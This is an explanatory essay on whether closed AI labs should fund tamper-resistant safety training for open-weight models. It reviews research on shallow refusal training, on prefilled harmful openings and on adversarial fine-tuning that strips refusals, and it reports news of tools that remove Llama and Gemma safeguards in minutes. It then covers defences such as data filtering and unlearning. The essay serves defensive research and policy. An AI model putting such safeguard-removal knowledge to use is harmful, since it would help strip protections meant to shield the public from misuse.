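# Should closed AI labs fund deep safety training for open-weight developers to use?

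## What is deep safety training, and why might a lab with secure weights ignore it?

Deep safety training is training meant to keep an AI model's safeguards working after someone has modified the model. It includes both the training a developer gives a nearly finished model and earlier choices, such as which data to leave out. It matters most for models that anyone can download, since whoever holds a copy can alter it. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers, where outsiders cannot alter them, so they have less reason to study the problem. One argument for studying it anyway is that developers who publish their models could use the results.

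### Weights, training and release

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks from the likely ones. Its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, determine those probabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further.

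Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety training, which aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, has mostly been done through fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate answers that people wrote, or the developer rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

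An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls, such as a chatbot or a paid programming interface. Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude is closed. Strictly defined, open source requires more than open weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. OpenAI, best known for closed models, also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

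Open release lets people run models privately with no data going back to a provider, adapt them to specific tasks, and do safety research that needs access to the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit such models, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Developers will very probably keep releasing open-weight models, so much depends on the state of the models' safeguards at release.

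### Why researchers call current safety training shallow

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named the weakness of those safeguards "shallow safety alignment", a term still in use. Its experiments on two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, are now dated, but most later work builds on them.

On their definition, safety training is shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a refusal. A little arithmetic shows how this can pass for safety. Split a harmful answer *h* into its first token *h₁* and the rest. The probability that the model gives that answer to a request *x* is

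P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if the model would be certain to complete it once given that token. Training can therefore stop the model from producing the answer from scratch without changing its behavior after the first token.

Qi and colleagues found that their two models came close to this pattern. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then achieved nearly the same effect as safety training by making the base models, which had none, begin each answer with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

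To see where safety training had changed the models, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every token of a harmful answer, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safety-trained Llama-2 gave harmful content close to 0% of the time when no opening was supplied, but 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when they supplied forty. In a separate experiment, further training raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two small updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, with the largest changes again at the opening tokens.

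They attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely generates a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one.

Later work has mostly confirmed this and offered a theory of why it happens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) both trace the shallowness to the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. The gradient is concentrated on the early tokens and weak on the later ones, and the second paper argues that repeated rounds of training do not correct the imbalance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with a staged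 one on three models, and the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. So the shallowness results from how developers usually train and need not be permanent, though *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as a known property of current models.

The evidence on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, is mixed. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families by tracking an internal signal associated with refusal. The signals partly matched while the models processed a harmful request, but the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply at the first token they generated, though the size of the drop varied a good deal between the three. Starting the working with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37.4%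 to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. These findings fit the 2024 result fairly well. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) fits it less well, because it found that safety declined steadily as the reasoning grew longer, which suggests the problem extends well beyond the opening.

There is also evidence that models carry more information about harm than their answers reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals separating harmful from harmless content became clearer as an answer went on, even when the model kept writing harmful content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, limits the shallowness claim to "selected models and settings" and notes that the experiments do not establish that training after pretraining affects only style. That limit seems right, since shallowness is well supported only as a description of refusal behaviour in the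 models whose internals researchers have examined, most of them small.

Qi and colleagues use "deep" in a narrower sense than deep safety training does, calling a model deeply aligned if it can recover after a harmful opening. Deep safety training has to meet a harder standard, because its safeguards must survive changes to the model's weights. In the 2024 experiments, extra training on examples that begin badly and turn into a refusal reduced how often Llama-2 gave harmful content after a five-token opening from 42.1% to 2.8%. But the model was still vulnerable to adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove a safeguard or restore a harmful capability.

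The relevant measure is therefore tamper resistance, meaning how much effort, data or money it takes to undo a safeguard when one holds the weights. Candidate methods range from filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data to using training algorithms designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues expect none of these methods to be absolute. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make this difficult.

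### Removal is now routine

Removing a model's refusals is now usually easy. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), carried by WXXI News, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their refusals removed by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Later in 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 with the same label.

In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026), Financial Times journalists report removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, with a freely available tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, that users had downloaded these 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that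 the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

These figures are rough measures of supply. The 13 million comes from the toolmaker, and a count of Hugging Face search results may include many variants of one original. Nobody can observe what people do with a model that runs on their own machine. NPR found only anecdotes, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room, along with legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and law enforcement. Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain growth of more than tenfold in about two years. UK AISI's testers reported that safeguards barely hindered their evaluations of recent open-weight models.

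### The weight-security objection

A closed lab can accept all of this and still conclude that the problem is someone else's, because it has safeguards outside the weights. It decides who gets an account, and it can run separate filters over requests and answers, watch for misuse, ban misusers, and repair a safeguard when someone finds a flaw. It can also withdraw a model that turns out badly. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News attributes this partly to Claude being a closed system that Anthropic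 oversees.

All these controls sit outside the weights, so they work whether or not the safety training would survive tampering. Customers don't have the weights to tamper with, so shallow refusals may be good enough behind these controls. Tamper resistance protects the lab only if the weights are stolen or leaked. A thief able to steal a leading model could probably also pay for prolonged fine-tuning, which is the attack most likely to defeat a safeguard. A lab that fears theft therefore seems better off spending its money on securing the weights. Good security prevents every misuse of a stolen model, including misuse that the designers of a tamper-resistant safeguard didn't anticipate. Deep methods can also have drawbacks in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues note that one pipeline for filtering pretraining data removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones.

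Secure weights don't completely separate a closed lab from the problems of open models. Closed labs also sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have shown that customers can use it to weaken a model's safeguards. But the lab runs that service and can set its rules. Qi and colleagues tested a fine-tuning procedure that restrains changes to the first few tokens. After training on the same harmful data, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this procedure and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure works only if the provider controls the training, so it can protect a closed lab's model but not a published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that malicious actors may study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A company that publishes some of its models also has a direct interest in safeguards that last. OpenAI, for example,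 removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models.

A lab that publishes no weights has no strong selfish reason to pay for tamper resistance. The research would benefit the lab itself only if its weights leaked, and it can reduce that risk in other ways.

### A gap of a few months

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. If the gap were much larger, closed labs could perhaps ignore deep safety training. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one index of capability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight index points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months and about seven points, so on this measure the gap had not been closing.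 Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of task that models can complete.

Cyber capability bears more directly on misuse. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from the previous November. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series, dated 16 October 2026, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

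Other government evaluators were more cautious about open-weight models' abilities. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, though its safeguards did nothing to block that work, The Decoder reported. UK AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Hardware also limits which models people can run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top. The effective lag is therefore longer than four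 months for a lone misuser, but not necessarily for a well-funded group.

Even the longer estimates leave little time. When a closed lab first finds that its model can do something dangerous, it can put filters, monitoring and account checks around the model. Some months later, an open-weight model of similar ability may be on Hugging Face, with refusals that users can remove in minutes. UK AISI describes the interval as preparation time for cyber defenders. Safety research that starts only once the danger appears has to produce results in the same interval, because later findings can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Some of that research is needed even sooner, because developers must decide what to leave out of the pretraining data before the training run begins. Casper and colleagues warn that a filtering mistake may come to light only at the end of a long run, when the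 remedy may be to train the model again from scratch.

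## What is the public-good argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The public-good argument is that a closed lab should study deep safety training and publish its findings, even though its own models have little need for it. Open-weight developers could use the published methods, and everyone whom a misused model might harm would be safer. The argument depends on some standard economics and on several claims about AI developers, any of which could be false.

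### Why markets undersupply research like this

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. A published recipe for filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data is a public good. Alibaba's use of it doesn't limit DeepSeek's, and once it is online, the lab that paid for it can't choose who benefits. Unpublished research has only the first property, because the lab can keep it secret or sell it, so it isn't a public good.

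Economists call a benefit that goes to parties who did not pay for it a spillover. Spillovers are good for the world, but they weaken the reason to pay, because a company weighs the whole cost of a project against only the part of the benefit it can keep. If a project would do a great deal of good in total but only a little for each party, no single party will fund it. Sharing the cost would solve this, except that each party does better still by free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit while the others pay.

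Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI safety research is especially likely to be undersupplied. Economists consistently find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets. Much of the cost of research is also upfront and stays the same however much a company sells, and competition leaves each company with less revenue to recover it. Trout strongly suspects that exploratory safety research is in short supply for these reasons, and he describes what it provides as "essentially a public good".

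He does not think this is true of all safety work. Companies have good reason to spend money on stopping their models from inventing facts, because doing so would win customers. They have also refined reinforcement learning from human feedback extensively. He expects them to underinvest in work on rare and severe harms, which brings no reliable advantage over competitors. Closed labs have even less reason to invest in deep safety training, because most of the people whom tamper resistance would protect are not their customers.

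*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls such benefits to non-customers positive externalities. A safer vehicle, for example, protects pedestrians as well as the people inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Misuse of a model on someone's own computer is hard to trace.

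*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports this argument with a formal model of a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but the supplier could invest too little because those firms did not fully pay it for the value its safety work created. A closed lab that publishes a method for open-weight developers probably has an even weaker incentive, because those developers, unlike the supplier's customers, pay it nothing.

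The public-good argument has more theory than evidence behind it. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, up from 68% a year earlier, but this measures opinion about the whole field. *The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025) called for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities, which is also expert opinion. Studies of pollution, another harm to third parties, disagree about whether competition reduces spending on prevention. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, and he proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. Still, the basic prediction is only that companies will underspend on research whose benefits go mostly to others, and tamper resistance for other companies' models is a clear case of such research.

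### Research as a public good, and models as public goods

Several researchers have called AI safety a public good, often in passing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write in a footnote to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that "Being a public good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". They offer this as a reason for an international research project with many contributors. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the idea was familiar inside closed labs by then. They also suggest that the project publish its safety findings for everyone to use, while its members could own or license any commercially valuable inventions.

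*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, argues that AI safety is a public good and that developers therefore have an incentive to free-ride on data that makes models safer. It adds that the cost to a developer of collecting such data depends on how much customers care about safety, which nobody had studied well. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about the term and examines whether the framework suits AI at all, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Elsewhere the phrase is mostly a slogan, as in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which uses it to introduce a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice.

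Casper and colleagues address open-weight safeguards most directly. They write that building the science of managing open-weight risks will provide "a collective good", and that private actors' incentives to develop robust safeguards for the most capable open-weight models are "currently limited". They add that, because no safeguard is absolute, a researcher who works on one takes a large risk of failure for a limited reward. Many in the group do this kind of research and would benefit from more funding for it, but Trout reaches a similar conclusion from general economics.

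A different claim, prominent in the July 2026 debate over open weights, is that open-weight models are themselves public goods. The industry letter of 24 July, which Anthropic did not sign, credits open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026, Microsoft's copy). Three days later, Axios reported on a post in which Dario Amodei answered accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In the post, on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

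Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes the weights of its Inkling models, makes nearly the same claim. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that safe open-weight models are "public goods" because they let many people take part in AI development and safety work and let outsiders inspect the choices made in training.

Both statements apply only to safe models, but the economic definition of a public good also covers dangerous ones. People can copy a dangerous open-weight model just as freely, and nobody can exclude criminals from using it. The two properties that spread the benefits of a safe model also spread the harms of a dangerous one.

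The claim about research and the claim about models are independent. Someone can think that developers should never publish powerful models and still want research that makes published models harder to misuse, or value open models and doubt that tamper resistance will ever work. Amodei's statement is therefore weak support for the view that closed labs should pay for such research. He mentions "promising methods" for making open-weight models safer, including work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, but his main proposal is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubts the letter's assertion that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

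### Five premises

Even if the research is a public good, a closed lab has reason to fund it only if the research ultimately reduces harm. That requires five things.

**The research has to succeed.** Someone must find a method that makes safeguards much harder to undo without ruining the model. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have generally broken existing defenses far sooner than the designers claimed. They also say that training after pretraining may never be able to remove some kinds of unwanted knowledge. Filtering pretraining data looks more promising, but its results have been mixed.

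**The lab has to publish the research in a form others can use.** Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology by filtering training data, but OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that success may depend on details of the implementation, and note that developers often leave out how much data they removed and how much computing power they used to do it. A developer who wanted to copy the method would need the filter itself, its settings and an account of what went wrong. Some of that detail is sensitive, since a list of the documents a filter removes would also show an attacker what to read.

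**Open-weight developers have to adopt the methods.** Even when a filtering method is free to copy, a developer still has to run the filter, check the results and accept any loss of ability in the finished model. The developers of the most downloaded open-weight models rarely report using tamper-resistant methods. Closed-lab research can still reach open-weight developers, as when Thinking Machines credits data-filtering research by Anthropic, the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI as a basis for its approach. But Thinking Machines describes filtering as an active research question and does not claim that the published methods already solve the problem.

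**Adoption has to reduce harm.** A safeguard can survive thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning and still be cheap to defeat. Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for attackers to get suitable training data. The cost might stop a casual misuser but hardly slow a well-funded group. People may also have other ways to do the same harm. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling, even with its refusals removed, was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. If that is right, a better safeguard on Inkling alone would prevent very little, because a misuser could use another model.

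**The closed lab's money has to add something that others would not supply.** Universities, nonprofits and governments already work on the problem. The Casper paper has 22 authors, and none lists a closed lab as an affiliation. The best case for the labs' involvement is that they have more computing power, better models and earlier knowledge of new dangers. Ho and colleagues think safety research may go best close to the development of advanced models. But they also describe safety researchers as very scarce, so a lab that moves some of them to tamper resistance loses the other work they would have done. An assessment of the project should count that lost work along with salaries and computing power.

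### A simple model of the benefit

Most of these premises fit into one formula. The harm that a research project can be expected to prevent is

harm prevented = q × e × Σ (a × h)

Here *q* is the chance that the research succeeds, and *e* is the share of harm that the method prevents in a model that uses it, after allowing for people who undo it. For each developer, *a* is the chance that it adopts the method, and *h* is the harm that would come through its models without the method. The symbol Σ means adding up *a × h* over all developers. Publication has no separate symbol because every other developer's *a* is zero if the lab keeps the method secret.

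Suppose there are five open-weight developers whose models are involved in 100 units of harm in total. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Developer | Harm (*h*) | Chance of adoption (*a*) | *a × h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |
| B | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 45.5 |

If the method prevents half of the harm (*e* = 0.5) and the research has a 30% chance of success (*q* = 0.3), then

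0.3 × 0.5 × 45.5 ≈ 6.8 units of harm prevented.

This figure is an average. Seven times out of ten the research fails and prevents nothing, and the other three times it prevents about 23 units on average. The two largest developers, A and B, account for 80% of the gain. Raising A's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would help as much as raising E's by 40.

Suppose that the research costs the equivalent of 1 unit of harm, and that the closed lab bears 5% of all the harm. The lab might bear some of the harm from other companies' models because a disaster involving an open-weight model could turn the public and regulators against AI companies in general. Trout describes how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry in this way. The lab's share of the benefit is then 5% of 6.8, or about 0.34, so the research returns almost seven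 times its cost to society but only about a third of its cost to the lab. On these numbers, any project with this benefit that costs between 0.34 and 6.8 units is worth funding for society as a whole but not for the lab alone.

The lab would have to bear about 15% of the harm before paying for the research alone made sense. Better adoption alone would not change its decision. Even if all five developers were certain to use the method, the research would prevent 15 units of harm on average, and the lab's share of that would be 0.75, still less than the cost.

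The same numbers illustrate free-riding. If twenty parties each bear 5% of the harm and split the cost equally, each pays 0.05 and gains 0.34, so all come out ahead. But any one of them could refuse to pay, leave the other nineteen to cover the cost, and still gain 0.34. If enough of them reason this way, nobody funds the research.

Real victims of misuse would be far more numerous and harder to organize than twenty parties. Trout's earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making developers liable, so that only they would need to coordinate. Car insurers set a precedent by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout observes that three insurers with 80% of the market can coordinate much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. But his insurance proposals cover accidents and exclude deliberate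 misuse, so they would not apply to most of the harm at issue here.

The formula leaves out the fifth premise because it ignores whether someone else would have done the research. A simple correction is to multiply the result by the chance that nobody else would produce the same method in time. If that chance is 50%, the lab's money prevents about 3.4 units of harm. The project remains worth its cost to society until the chance falls to about 15%. Timing matters because a method that arrives a year earlier could protect several generations of models whose weights nobody can recall.

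The formula also treats the harm passing through each developer's models as fixed. Some harmful users would switch to unprotected models, so the research would prevent less harm than the formula predicts. The research could also change how many models developers publish. Thinking Machines expects each new defense to let it release models it would previously have considered too risky. If the defense works as well as the company believes, those releases bring benefits that the formula does not count. If it works less well, they add harm, and the company cannot withdraw them.

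## Which methods could be shared, and how well do they work?

A developer can try to build a lasting safeguard into a finished model or control what the model learns during pretraining. Methods for finished models are older and much cheaper to try. Changing pretraining has produced safeguards that take far more work to undo, though none has proved permanent.

Researchers usually measure that work by attacking their own models. They fine-tune the protected model on text about the forbidden subject and count the tokens or steps it takes to perform as well as an unprotected one. A step is one update to the weights, based on one batch of text, and batch sizes differ so much that step counts from different papers are hard to compare. Nearly all the experiments use a harmless stand-in for the real hazard. For example, a team might try to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its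 knowledge of biology, because medicine is easy to test and nobody has to handle weapons research.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

The simplest candidate is Qi and colleagues' extra training on answers that begin badly and turn into a refusal. Each training example joins a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. Training raises

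log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

where *k* varies from example to example. The model therefore learns to refuse from many points in an answer, including points well past the opening. The developer mixes in ordinary requests so that the model stays useful.

Any developer could add this method to its fine-tuning without a new pretraining run. Sharing it with open-weight developers would help against people who manipulate the start of an answer, but it would do little against people who change the weights, because the trained model was still vulnerable to adversarial fine-tuning.

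### Training against simulated tampering

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a way to prepare a model for changes to its weights. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), is a loop. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. It then measures how much harmful ability has returned in the copy, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. After many rounds with varied attacks, the developer hopes to reach weights from which harmful ability is hard to recover. In simplified form, training minimizes

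(harmful ability after a simulated attack) + λ × (error on ordinary text)

where the number λ sets how strongly the method protects ordinary ability.

TAR is now mostly of historical interest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left it out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) because it was delicate and took a lot of compute to run. They added that two outside teams had found it poor at resisting fine-tuning, and that it made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas.

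Other methods for finished models try to scramble the harmful knowledge directly. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal signals for harmful text become unrelated to the original ones, while its signals for harmless text stay the same. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the signals for a forbidden subject toward a random pattern. Researchers often compare newer methods against both.

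Designers often report that these defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps, and many methods fail within dozens. The few that held out longer usually removed much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason the defenses fail is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, so a slightly different attack gets through.

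Even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo these safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues continued training their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove such a safeguard by accident.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

If the pretraining data contain almost nothing on a subject, fine-tuning has to teach it from the start, because the model has little knowledge of it to revive. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They targeted the knowledge behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology that stands in for truly dangerous information.

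Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document in the training set for technical terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in without further checks. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. It scores the remaining documents, and the pipeline drops those that score above a threshold. Because the classifier reads only a small share of the text, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the main model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, the specialized chips used to train models.

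The researchers' "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. That removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which was rich in scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter also dropped every flagged document in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, which nearly halved the removals there. Both filters err on the side of removing too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter had a precision of 44% when it caught 98% of hazardous text, so more than half of what it removed was harmless.

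The researchers also had to fix the test, because a program that always picked the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing. They discarded the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and built a second format that scores each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no clear loss on general tests of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and reading.

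The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not very large in absolute terms, and they place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good hazardous text to train on. Their attacks show only the minimum that a better attacker could recover. The models were also weak for their size, because training stopped once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-Bio.

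In the same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to find and remove whole documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* summarizes the result as a reduction in harmful abilities that kept the beneficial ones. It rates training data curation and audits that give testers full access to a model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. That rating is a best guess by a team that had taken part in *Deep Ignorance*.

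### Filtering by the word

Removing whole documents from training data is crude, because an otherwise harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph and a model can learn from short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Rathi lists Anthropic as one of his two affiliations, so a closed lab's researcher has published a method that others can copy.

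The researchers first had to label tokens as medical or not, because no existing dataset did. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler features that people can often interpret, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the marks to neighboring tokens to catch whole phrases. They used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a small classifier that needed little compute, and used it to label the rest of the pretraining data. They then either left the medical tokens visible to the model but didn't train it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

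When both methods damaged medical knowledge equally, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Filtered models of this size scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Undoing the token filter took roughly ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

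Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model easier to control, even though the model had never seen the material it should refuse to discuss. After refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered one and did not become noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who adopts a filter therefore also has to check how it interacts with later safety training.

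### Training against the removed text

A filter normally throws the hazardous documents away. Instead, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them as negative examples during pretraining. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error on the text it sees. Their method adds an occasional step in the opposite direction, which increases the error on the removed text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

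θ ← θ − η ∇L(retained text)

θ ← θ + cη ∇L(removed text)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the prediction error, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, η for the size of an ordinary step, and *c* for the strength of the suppression. The researchers took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the training data and used the top 5% for suppression.

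In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning with suppression as with filtering alone. With RMU, which they applied after filtering, it took only about 1.5 times as much. General text prediction got only very slightly worse. Biology suffered more, as it does with filtering alone. The error on biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 without it. The error on medical questions rose by 4.09 with suppression and 1.27 without it, so the extra damage was mostly to the knowledge they meant to remove.

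The method has two weaknesses. In the longest attacks, its lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared, though it had done much better on medical text. Classifier errors also matter more than in plain filtering, because a harmless document wrongly marked as medical is removed from the training data and may also become a negative example. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so the size of this problem is unknown.

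A related idea, teaching a model false information about the hazard, has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their hazardous documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the rewritten documents still exposed them to the subject's vocabulary and style.

### Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts

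Filtering depends on finding nearly all the hazardous text. Developers can instead train the model on everything, steer the hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network, and delete that part before release. Cloud and colleagues introduced this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. Later versions come mostly from Anthropic and its collaborators.

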